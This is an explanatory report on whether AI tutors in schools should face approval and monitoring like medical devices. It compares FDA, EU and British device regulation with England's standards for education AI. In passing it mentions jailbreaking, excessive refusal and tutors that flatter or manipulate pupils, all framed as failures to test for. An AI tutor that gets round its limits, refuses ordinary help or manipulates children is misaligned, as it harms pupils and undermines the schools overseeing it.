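# Should AI tutors in schools be approved and monitored like medical devices?

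## What AI tutors are and who decides whether a school may use one

An AI tutor is software that uses artificial intelligence to explain things to pupils, ask them questions and comment on their answers. Most AI tutors now run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to reply fluently to whatever a person types. Khanmigo, from the American non-profit Khan Academy, covers mathematics, science and the humanities. Rori teaches mathematics through WhatsApp messages. In most places, a school may use such a product without approval from any public body. The maker of a medical device, by contrast, must usually satisfy a regulator before selling it and must report harm afterwards. Whether AI tutors should face similar rules depends on what they do, how schools choose them now, and what an approval could establish.

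### A session on fractions

Suppose a ten-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/3 and types 2/5. She has added the tops and then the bottoms, which is a common mistake. A well-designed AI tutor replies with a question instead of the right answer: is 2/5 more or less than a half? She works out that it is less and sees that this is odd, because she started with a half and added something to it. She still doesn't know what to do next, so the tutor gives a more direct hint, suggesting that she draw a bar, cut it into six equal parts and shade the half and the third. That gives her 3/6 and 2/6, which add up to 5/6. The tutor then prompts her to explain in her own words why the parts had to be the same size, and sets her 1/4 + 2/3 to check whether she can manage without the drawing.

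These moves come from research on human tutors. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Closser and colleagues, 2026) reviews that research. It describes expert tutors who begin with indirect cues and leading questions, so that the pupil does most of the thinking. They demonstrate a method or reduce the problem to a part the pupil can manage only when the pupil is stuck. According to the review, explanations help most when pupils put them in their own words.

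A language model does not reliably behave like this unless somebody sets it up to. The developer writes standing instructions that the pupil never sees (the "system prompt"), may attach lesson material, and sometimes trains the model further on examples of teaching. The model then composes each reply from those instructions and the conversation so far. Vanacore and colleagues observe that current tutors tend to rely on the underlying model's default behaviour, often with little added beyond well-crafted prompts. With another product, the same girl might simply get 5/6 with a neat explanation, or even praise for 2/5.

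### How AI tutors differ from similar software

AI tutors are most similar to general chatbots, and both may run on the same language model. They differ in their purpose and in the instructions and limits that a developer has put around the model. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from a Stanford University group that studies tutoring, says general-purpose tools often work like homework helpers or answer engines, whereas developers build student-focused tools around learning goals and a curriculum. Mote (2026), who heads the American education non-profit InnovateEDU, was harsher, testifying to a US Senate subcommittee that consumer chatbots "do not teach; they indulge".

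However, the line between AI tutors and general chatbots is unclear. Mote also told the senators that most software sold to schools as educational is consumer technology with an educational layer on top. Meanwhile, K-12 Dive reported that Google had added a "Guided Learning" mode to its Gemini chatbot and that Anthropic's Claude offered a tutoring tool for college students. Anyone who wants to regulate AI tutors therefore has to decide when a chatbot counts as one.

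Schools also have long experience of older, rule-based tutoring software, which researchers call intelligent tutoring systems. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) explains that these programs typically select from responses that people scripted beforehand, and that they struggle with questions outside the planned paths. In the fractions example, developers would have foreseen the answer 2/5 and stored a hint for it. A pupil who typed "but why can't I just add them?" would probably have got nothing useful. A language model can respond to that question, which is its main attraction as a tutor. However, nobody can read all its replies before release, as a reviewer could with stored hints. The older software's good research record, which Burns sets out, also does not automatically apply to products that work so differently.

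Tools for teachers are easier to tell apart because an adult, rather than the child, uses the software. They draft lesson materials, group pupils with similar needs, or suggest to a human tutor what to try next. Some arrangements fall in between. Google DeepMind and the British learning platform Eedi ran sessions in which a language model wrote the tutoring messages and human tutors reviewed each one before the pupil saw it. Products that a child uses without an adult reading the messages first are a harder case for regulators.

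### Who decides now

In the United States the buyer is usually a school district, the local body that runs an area's public schools. According to *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026), the vendor usually signs an agreement on how it will handle pupils' data, fills in a security questionnaire, and passes legal, privacy and security reviews. None of these steps tests whether children learn from the product. No federal agency approves the product either, and the US Department of Education has given districts little guidance on buying AI. Carol Birks, the superintendent of schools in Allentown, Pennsylvania, told Sequeira that each district bears the whole burden of these decisions.

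Some states offer advice but leave the checking to schools. In *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools*, Pennsylvania officials ask schools to check a vendor's terms and data practices, whether pupils with disabilities can use the tool, and whether learning improves. A few districts do a good deal of checking. Sumner County in Tennessee tried Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and has kept it since. Chicago blocks unapproved outside AI products from its school network. A trial like Sumner County's is useful, but five days in one classroom can show little more than whether a tool confuses or bores pupils.

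In April 2024, the Los Angeles school district issued guidelines under which it would screen AI tools for data privacy and teachers would seek parents' consent for certain apps, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year*. The district launched its own chatbot, Ed, alongside the guidelines and shut it down three months later. It had paid $3 million to the company behind Ed, AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy and whose founder faced fraud charges. Screening for data privacy would hardly have caught the company's problems.

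Burch, Byon and colleagues (2026) surveyed leaders in 27 large urban districts for *How Districts Can Align AI with Students' Civil Rights*, which has the best numbers on current practice. Over 80 percent said that their AI contracts contained at least four privacy and data protections. Only about half had any procedure for checking whether a tool was biased against some groups of pupils, and in 65 percent of the districts teachers had little or no part in the purchase. The leaders were describing their own districts, so actual practice may be worse. The researchers also found that none of the highest-earning vendors in their sample had the strongest level of research backing for its main products. Several of the big vendors they name are known mainly for monitoring or record-keeping software, so this is weaker evidence against AI tutors in particular.

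Districts mostly rely on vendors' claims about whether a product works. Mote told the Senate that they routinely buy products based on marketing promises or general popularity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* points out that many districts lack the capacity to evaluate such claims. Outside evidence is also often missing. In September 2026, Apfel reported in *Study* on a brief by EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials. Of ten vendors that had built AI features into their products, one supplied third-party evidence that the features improved results.

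Much AI use also bypasses school purchasing, so checks at the point of purchase don't cover, for example, a chatbot on a pupil's own phone. Mote calls generative AI an "arrival technology", meaning that pupils and teachers brought it into school through their personal accounts before any district had evaluated it.

In England, the decision is usually made by a school or an academy trust, an organisation that runs one or more state schools. The government has published safety standards for suppliers, *Generative AI* (2025). Schools may also use them to judge products, but the standards are guidance and do not confer approval. According to *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026), the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body, offers schools a checklist, and ministers have proposed a government-run certification scheme. Some large American districts have instead limited AI use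 while they consider it. According to *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools* (Merod, 2026), New York City has paused classroom AI, and Los Angeles has restricted all pupils' use of AI tools for the 2026–27 school year.

A school district buys an AI tutor without the earlier outside review that a hospital can rely on when it buys an infusion pump, the machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Before the pump goes on sale, a regulator, or an outside body working under the regulator's rules, reviews the maker's evidence that it is safe and works for a stated use. The hospital still compares prices, checks that the pump suits its wards, trains the nurses and arranges maintenance, but nobody expects its purchasing department to establish that the pump delivers the right dose. If a pump kills somebody, the maker has a legal duty to report the death.

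### Some terms

A *readiness gate* is the point at which someone decides whether a product may be used with pupils, together with the evidence that the decision requires. This report uses the term for convenience, and it is not the name of any official standard. A district's privacy review is a readiness gate, though a narrow one, and a national licence would also be one. The hospital's pump is subject to *premarket review*, which is a check by a regulator or assessor before a product may be sold. It is also subject to *post-market surveillance*, in which somebody collects information about harms and performance in ordinary use after release, and acts on it.

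Evidence about teaching often comes from *randomised trials*, in which researchers randomly choose which pupils, classes or schools get the tutor and which carry on as before, then compare the two groups. Random assignment matters because keen schools tend to take up new tools first, and their pupils might have done well anyway. With enough pupils, it spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a gap in later scores probably comes from the tutor.

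Trials report that gap in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. The calculation is simple:

effect = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose pupils with the tutor average 63 points, pupils without it average 60, and the standard deviation (SD) is 15. The effect is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 SD. If the scores follow the usual bell curve, the average pupil with the tutor would rank about 58th from the bottom among 100 pupils without it, instead of 50th. Researchers use this unit to compare trials that used different tests. It does not measure whether the test covered something worth learning or whether the gain lasted.

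### What a gate can ask

People who ask whether an AI tutor is "ready" are often combining four separate questions: whether the product is safe, whether it teaches, whether it is lawful, and whether the particular school can use it well. A product can pass on one and fail on another.

Safety questions are about harm to the child, for example from a sexual or frightening reply, or from a bad response when a pupil mentions self-harm. Whether the product teaches depends on whether pupils know more afterwards than they would have known without it. The tutor that hands over 5/6 is safe, at least in that session, but may teach nothing. Legal questions, which take up most of the effort in current reviews, cover data protection, disability access and discrimination. In the United States, the relevant laws include the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, which governs pupils' education records,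 and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which limits what online services may collect from children under 13.

Approving software, however strictly, does not get pupils to use it, and it is easy to forget that the school affects whether they do. The National Student Support Accelerator cites a study of 181,000 pupils who had access to a supplementary mathematics platform. Only 5 percent reached the recommended 30 minutes a week, and 41 percent never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57 percent of the variation in use.

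Different people are best placed to judge a product's safety, its teaching, and a school's readiness to use it. One competent body could test a product's safety once and share the result with every school, and it could do much the same with evidence on teaching. California already does something similar for privacy. Vendors sign a common data agreement, and districts look them up in a database instead of negotiating separately. But only the school can say whether it has the devices, the timetable and the trained staff.

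Evidence on teaching from one school does not always apply in another either. Janice Mak, of Arizona State University, told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who was piloting an AI tool and noticed that it misread or unfairly penalised pupils who were still learning English. A central test that included few such pupils could easily have missed this.

Two differences from medicine affect the whole comparison. The first is that nearly all users of AI tutors in schools are children, whereas the typical user of a medical device is an adult. Adults choose the tutor for pupils, who are seldom free to decline it in the classroom.

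The other difference is that a faulty pump may do visible damage within hours, while a tutor's effects on what a pupil can do alone may take months or years to show. In *Schools Are Largely on Their Own on Developing AI Policies*, Mak expects the effects of AI on learners and teachers to take years to become clear. In *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed*, a scoping report for England's Department for Education, researchers warn that AI tools are changing faster than traditional research cycles can follow.

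## How regulators decide that a medical device is ready for use

In the United States, an infusion pump's maker has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency that also regulates medicines. The FDA decides how much evidence to require based on what the maker says the product is for and how much harm it could do. It requires almost none for a tongue depressor, but clinical trials for a new heart valve. The European Union leaves most of the checking to accredited outside companies, and Britain adds a separate judgement on whether a product is worth its price.

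### Intended use

American law broadly treats a product, including software, as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), gives the example of an AI tool that transcribes a doctor's notes. The FDA probably could not regulate that tool. If the same software also suggested a diagnosis, the FDA could regulate that function as a device.

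A maker that applies to the FDA states its product's *intended use*, which is its general purpose, such as detecting eye disease in photographs. It also states the *indications for use*, which name the condition, the patients and the setting. The FDA's decision covers only what the maker has named, so permission to sell a test for adults in clinics does not extend to selling it for children at home.

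Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the exclusions cover administrative tools, patient records and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. They also cover some software that advises doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendation. For this last exclusion, Congress relied on a competent adult to catch the software's mistakes.

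Whether the FDA reviews a product depends heavily on how its maker describes it. Sandalow and colleagues report that some companies avoid review by leaving out explicit medical claims or presenting a product as a wellness tool, and that consumers may not realise nobody has reviewed it. Commercial chatbots also fall outside the FDA's remit, although many people ask them about their health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers this one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. A similar rule for schools would cover a product sold as an AI tutor but could easily miss the same product sold as a homework helper.

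### The three risk classes

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Their makers must follow the rules for all devices, which include registering with the FDA, meeting manufacturing standards and reporting harm. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most infusion pumps and nearly all AI software. For these, the FDA can add "special controls", which are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Class III covers devices that keep people alive or could cause serious harm if they failed, such as pacemakers.

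The FDA rarely works out a new device's risk from scratch. It keeps several thousand product categories, each with a risk class. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026), a law review article highly critical of the agency, describes the usual procedure. The maker proposes the category that best fits its product's purpose, and the product takes on that category's class unless the FDA objects.

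### The three American routes

Most class II devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*. The maker picks a similar device that is legally on sale, called the predicate, and argues that its own is substantially equivalent. Suppose a company wants to sell an infusion pump with a touchscreen, and its predicate is an older pump with buttons. The FDA first checks that both pumps have the same intended use. Because the technology differs, the company must also show that the touchscreen raises no new kind of safety question and that the new pump is as safe and effective as the old one. It may not need to test the pump on patients. Instead, it might measure the flow rate in a laboratory, test the alarms, and watch nurses program doses to see whether they make mistakes.

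*De Novo* classification is for products of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The maker has to show that general and special controls are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new category and writes special controls for it. Later products can then use the device as their predicate.

*Premarket approval* is for class III devices. The FDA requires good evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, rather than evidence that it matches another device. This evidence usually comes from clinical trials.

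| Route | Which devices | Main evidence | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, with a similar device on sale | Comparison with that device, often without a clinical trial | 90 days |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on sale | Tests of the device itself, often including clinical data | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Robust clinical evidence | 180 days, or longer with an outside panel |

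The targets count only the days the application is with the FDA, so the real wait is often longer. Strictly speaking, only products that went through the last route are "FDA-approved", though companies and newspapers use the phrase for all three.

### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union has no central agency that clears devices. Its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sorts them by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of an ordinary class I device declares for itself that the device meets the rules. For anything riskier, the maker hires a *notified body*, an organisation, usually a private company, that a national government has authorised to assess devices.

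In a *conformity assessment*, the notified body's staff inspect the maker's quality system and read its technical file. The file includes a clinical evaluation, which sets out the maker's evidence that the device works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For the lower classes, the evaluation can draw on published studies of equivalent devices. For class III devices and implants, the maker normally has to run its own clinical studies. If the assessors are satisfied, they issue a certificate, and the maker can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or above, so a notified body has to assess it.

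The maker chooses and pays its own assessor, which is a weakness. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. After the fraud came to light in 2010, the EU tightened its supervision of notified bodies and required them to make unannounced inspections.

### Britain's separate check on value

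In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is responsible for the safety of devices, but it seldom reviews one itself before sale. "Approved bodies", the British equivalent of notified bodies, review all but the lowest-risk devices. Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark. The MHRA decides which organisations may act as approved bodies, keeps a register of devices and can order a dangerous one off the market.

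A device may be safe and do what its maker says but still be a waste of the health service's money. Committees at the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judge value for money by comparing a product with the care patients already get, and asking how much health it adds and at what cost.

A medical device can be legal to sell without being recommended for use. In 2023, NICE assessed AI software that reads chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. Companies could already sell such software, but NICE found too little evidence of benefit and recommended it only for research. In 2025, it backed four software products that help doctors spot broken bones, for use while hospitals collected more evidence. The equivalent in schools would be for one body to judge whether an AI tutor is safe and another to judge whether it teaches enough to be worth buying.

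### A worked example: IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, which is called diabetic retinopathy. Patients often notice nothing until they have begun to lose their sight, so doctors advise regular eye checks, but many people miss them. IDx, a company in Iowa, wanted to offer the check in ordinary clinics. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the company's software, IDx-DR, reports within about a minute whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the pictures. Since nothing comparable was on sale, IDx took the De Novo route.

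Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. It enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The company froze the software before the trial began. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after a few hours' training, which made the test more realistic than one with expert photographers.

At the same visit, specialist photographers took a fuller set of images, including a scan of the retina. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin then graded these images without seeing the software's answer, and their grade was the reference diagnosis.

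The trial had two main measures:

sensitivity = patients with the disease whom the software flagged ÷ all patients with the disease

specificity = patients without the disease whom the software passed ÷ all patients without the disease

Low sensitivity would leave sick people untreated, and low specificity would send healthy people to specialists unnecessarily. The researchers set the thresholds at 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity before they saw any results. This mattered because a company that sets thresholds afterwards can choose ones its device has already met.

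The software and the reading centre both produced a usable result for 819 patients. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5 percent. The trial had recruited extra patients who were likely to have retinopathy, and after correcting for that, Abràmoff and colleagues put the figures at 87.2 and 90.7 percent. Both exceeded their thresholds, sensitivity only narrowly. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be somewhat below the 85 percent threshold.

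The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It put the new category in class II, with special controls that also require clinical performance data from later products. A rival, EyeArt, received 510(k) clearance in 2020 with IDx-DR as its predicate, after its maker had run its own clinical trial.

Researchers in the IDx-DR trial checked each of the device's answers against images from the same visit. They didn't need to follow patients for years to see who went blind, because earlier research had shown that timely treatment prevents much of the loss of sight. Correct detection was therefore a sound *surrogate outcome*, a quick measure used in place of the slower result that matters. Evaluators of an AI tutor can't rely on a quick test in this way unless somebody first shows that it predicts lasting learning.

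The trial also did not show whether having the device in a clinic would change what happened to patients. Evidence of a benefit came in 2024, six years after the FDA's decision, when Wolf and colleagues published a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. The participants were aged 8 to 21, too young for the device's original indications. All of those offered the AI check on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way.

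### How AI devices usually get through

IDx-DR went through a much more extensive review than the typical AI device. The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 235 in 2024, according to Kim. About three quarters of the products are for radiology, where they mark or measure something in a scan, and most of the products overall are predictive tools rather than chatbots.

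Kim counted 1,247 devices and calculates that 96 percent of them came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. Only 16 were in class III, and the rest were in class II.

The best count of clinical testing comes from Windecker and colleagues, who reviewed the public summaries of 903 AI devices for *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices, or 56 percent. According to their summaries, another 24 percent had no such study, and the summaries for the rest were unclear. Of the 505, 41 had a prospective study, in which researchers recruit patients and follow them forward, and 12 had a randomised trial. Many of the others relied on stored scans. The FDA's reviewers may have seen more evidence, since public summaries leave things out. Even so, randomised trials, which education researchers would want for an AI tutor, are very rare.

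### Why clearance is not proof of benefit

Kim mainly criticizes the comparison on which 510(k) clearance depends. A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so chains of clearances go back decades, in many cases to products from before 1976, when Congress created the system. Each device may differ only slightly from its predicate, but the latest can work quite differently from the original. If nobody ever showed that the original helped patients, being equivalent to it doesn't show that the latest device does.

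He also objects that regulators classify products by their purpose and largely ignore how they work. Software that outlines organs with a neural network can share a category, and therefore a risk level, with software that only adjusts a picture's brightness. An app that analyses snoring and one that assesses strokes in the first few hours are both in class II. Kim found that the five largest categories of AI device, which contain nearly half of all the products, have no special controls written for AI.

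The 510(k) route can require testing, contrary to Kim's claim that it has no such requirements. The Congressional Research Service lists performance testing as one basis on which the FDA judges equivalence, and special controls can also require clinical data, as they did for EyeArt. However, the route often doesn't include a trial in patients.

More generally, a device can be accurate in tests and still make no difference to patients, and stricter review does not always prevent this. In 1998 the FDA gave full premarket approval to software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and American clinics adopted such tools widely. The software marked many cancers, as its makers had said, but a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that radiologists did no better with this kind of help. Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with such software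 and 130,000 that they had read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it.

The FDA has defended its clearance process, saying in a statement reproduced in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* that listed devices had undergone "a focused review of the devices' overall safety and effectiveness", including whether the studies covered suitably diverse patients. The law requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but not that a new device improve on existing care. Longer trials also cost money, and Sandalow and colleagues report that some makers have already dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of getting them authorised. The FDA itself had nearly 15 percent fewer staff in September 2025 than in 2023.

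This defence is reasonable for a tool that measures a tumour, because a doctor can check the measurement and already knows how to use it. It is weaker for products whose value depends on how people respond to them over time, such as AI tutors.

### A board exam for generative AI

The IDx-DR trial was manageable because the software analysed one kind of picture and gave one of a few possible answers. A chatbot that advises patients can receive any question, and may answer the same one differently on different days. The FDA has little experience with such products. In September 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI. The consultancy Innolitics disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), citing the FDA's December 2025 clearance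 of UpDoc, a product with a language model. But Innolitics also describes UpDoc as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be about what counts as a generative device.

In August 2026, the FDA set out its ideas in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. The FDA also left open whether it would need new legal powers.

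Regulators usually test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, the FDA wrote that the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", in a passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) compares this to assessing doctors. Nobody tests a medical student on every case she might meet in her career. She sits exams that sample what she knows, works under supervision, and faces further checks once she is in practice. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative devices.

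The FDA proposes to make the process more demanding for riskier software, and to judge risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving neutral information, through telling someone what to do, to acting by itself. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Among the FDA's examples listed by Innolitics, suggesting a cream for poison ivy is rated low on both scales. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is rated high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating.

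Two details of the risk scheme would matter for AI tutors. The FDA suggests that the same software may be riskier for patients than for doctors, because patients are less able to tell when it is wrong. A ten-year-old learning fractions would have much the same difficulty spotting a tutor's mistakes. The FDA also wants to judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can gradually turn into instructions.

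The exam, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would have up to ten parts. According to Innolitics, these include tests of whether the software recognises an emergency, stays within its role when a user tries to manipulate it, flags uncertainty, calculates doses correctly, and performs as well for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. Refusing too often would also count as a failure. The examiners would test the finished product, not just the underlying language model, and would have to be independent of the product's maker and the model's developer.

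A high score might still mean little if the model had met the questions during training, and the FDA acknowledges this problem with public tests. It therefore proposes a further stage, "clinical confirmation", with five methods in rising order of rigour:

- running the product on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which it works alongside real care but nobody acts on its answers
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
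- review by clinicians of its answers in real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

Some products would not need a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice.

The comparison with doctors has limits. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, some members had already likened regulating language models to evaluating doctors, but Sandalow and colleagues note that they also recognised important differences, since AI systems do not reason as people do. An exam for doctors can be short because examiners have a good idea of what else someone who passes is likely to know. They have much less basis for inferring this about a language model, which may handle a rare disease well and then get a simple unit conversion wrong. The FDA's ten-part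 list is an attempt to deal with this by testing more things separately.

The most contested question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which makes its money from FDA applications, strongly supports this, arguing that a trial tests one version of a product at one moment and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything, whereas monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Kim distrusts the trend. He accepts that the agency might make it work with enough money and political will, but says that its record on surveillance and timely intervention is not "particularly stellar". Owens welcomed the emphasis on monitoring because she thinks current standards are too loose. Kim's worry seems more serious, because monitoring can replace earlier evidence only if someone is required to do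 it and can act on the results.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach* counted more than 500 responses. Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, welcomed the two risk scales but asked for refinements and warned that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

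The FDA says it will use the responses to develop guidance but has given no date. The law firm Covington expects formal policy to take months or years, and notes that nobody yet knows how the two scales would map onto classes I to III (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA previously took about six years to go from a 2019 discussion paper, which first suggested agreeing on updates to AI devices in advance, to final guidance in August 2025.

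## The readiness gates proposed for AI in schools

England, the European Union and the United States have begun to set conditions for AI in schools, but they check different things. The English government has written detailed standards for how an AI tutor should behave and is consulting on a safety certificate for education software. The EU treats some tutors as high-risk but lets their makers check their own products. US federal law defines good evidence that a product improves learning, but the definition only controls how districts spend certain funds, so a tutor without such evidence can still be sold.

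### England's thirteen standards

The Department for Education, which oversees schools in England, published the first version of its standards, *Generative AI*, in January 2025. The department described the outcomes it wanted and left suppliers to decide how to achieve them. It then reviewed more research, interviewed more experts and held discussions in schools with over 1,000 pupils, according to the slides *Generative AI in Education* (2026). In January 2026 it added four standards, on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. These are much more specific than the first version and even include phrases that a tutor should avoid.

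| Standard | What the department expects | Products covered |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The supplier states the product's purpose, subject and users, and has evidence for its claims | All |
| Educational use cases | The supplier picks from eight categories, such as "digital assistant", which includes tutors | All |
| Filtering | The product blocks harmful content throughout a conversation, including in other languages and on pupils' own devices | For pupils |
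| Monitoring and reporting | The product keeps logs and alerts staff to harmful content or signs that a child may be at risk | For pupils |
| Security | The product resists "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its limits | For pupils and teachers |
| Privacy and data protection | The supplier explains its use of data in language that children understand, and assesses the risks throughout the product's life | For pupils and teachers |
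| Intellectual property | The supplier does not train models on pupils' or teachers' work without permission | For pupils and teachers |
| Design and testing | The supplier tests each new version, with a realistic range of users | For pupils and teachers |
| Governance | The supplier assesses risks, handles complaints and makes its safety policies available | For pupils and teachers |
| Cognitive development | The product makes pupils think before it gives answers | For pupils |
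| Emotional and social development | The product does not act like a person or a friend, and limits pupils' time on it | For pupils |
| Mental health | The product detects signs of distress and directs the pupil to human help | For pupils |
| Manipulation | The product does not flatter, pressure or mislead users | For pupils and teachers |

The standards on purpose and use cases resemble the device regulators' idea of intended use. A supplier should state which pupils its product is for, including their age and any special educational needs, and should review this whenever it adds a feature. As with devices, a supplier could avoid some rules by changing how it labels its product. The department's list of products for the cognitive development standard includes digital assistants but leaves out research and writing aids, which the department accepts may give full solutions more readily. The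 list is only illustrative, but a company that called its tutor a writing aid could use it to argue that the tutor may give out answers.

### Making pupils do the thinking

Under the cognitive development standard in *Generative AI*, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default, so it should not simply give 5/6 to the girl who typed 2/5. It should begin with hints, ask the pupil to try a step or explain what she understands, and show the full solution only after a genuine attempt. If the product also has a mode that gives answers more freely, pupils should face some obstacle, or need a teacher's approval, before they can switch to it.

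The product should also track how often pupils try to avoid doing the thinking themselves, which the department calls cognitive offloading. For example, a pupil might click a button that reveals the solution, paste text into the answer box, or accept an auto-complete suggestion that supplies most of the answer. Teachers should receive figures on how often pupils ask for this kind of help and how much of it the product provides.

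The department also expects suppliers to consult teachers and psychologists, to train their technical staff in child safety, and to have experts monitor the product's effects on pupils' development. Each supplier should publish a child-development impact plan containing its design hypotheses, the outcomes it will measure and how often it will review them. This plan is the closest the department comes to asking for proof of learning, but a supplier can publish one before it has any results, and the department sets no minimum effect.

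Suppliers should also have "robust and transparent evidence" for any claims they make, so a company that says its tutor raises mathematics scores should be able to show that it does. The department doesn't say what kind of study is sufficient, so a supplier could offer a randomised trial or a teacher satisfaction survey. A supplier that makes no claim about scores may not have to provide either.

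The limits on answers are a sensible defence against copying, but they also commit suppliers to a particular way of teaching. Beginners often learn well from complete worked examples. In 1985, the psychologists John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students who studied worked algebra examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised by solving problems. A tutor that showed a ten-year-old exactly how to add 1/2 and 1/4 before asking her about 1/2 and 1/3 would depart from the department's default, but it might teach her more than one that started with hints.

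It's also unclear what counts as a genuine attempt. A pupil who learns that the tutor reveals the solution after one wrong answer can type any number to see it. But a strict tutor might refuse to help a child who is stuck. The *Call for Submissions* from AIEOU, an Oxford University group that studies AI in education, invites people to imagine products that meet the standards, fail them or raise hard questions of interpretation. Assessors would need many such cases before two of them could be expected to reach the same verdict on the same tutor.

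### Emotional dependence and manipulation

The department does not want pupils to treat an AI tutor as a person. A product should describe what it does ("this system generates suggestions from curriculum data") instead of using phrases such as "I think". It should avoid names, avatars and characters that suggest a personality, except in short, clearly marked role play, such as practising a conversation in French. It should never tell a pupil "You can trust me" or "No one else will understand", and it should not draw her into talking about her feelings or family. It should occasionally suggest that she ask a classmate or teacher.

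The product should also have default time limits. When a pupil reaches a hard limit, the session should end and stay closed until a teacher or administrator resets it, and a teacher who overrides the limit should record why. The product should not change its manner when a pupil tries to leave, or keep asking questions without a teaching reason.

Many current products would have to change to meet this standard, because chatbots routinely say "I" and companies often give them friendly names. Meeting it would also reduce pupils' privacy. To detect dependence, a product has to record how long each child uses it and identify when the child shares personal information. It should report worrying patterns to the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The department tells suppliers to store as little data as possible and to restrict who sees it, but a product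 can't check for signs of dependence without monitoring pupils fairly closely.

The mental health standard involves still more monitoring, for signs of distress such as mentions of self-harm, sudden increases in requests for help, and spikes in use at night. Depending on how serious the signs are, the product should point the pupil to suitable support or alert the safeguarding lead. It should always direct the pupil to a person, and its supplier should publish a crisis protocol.

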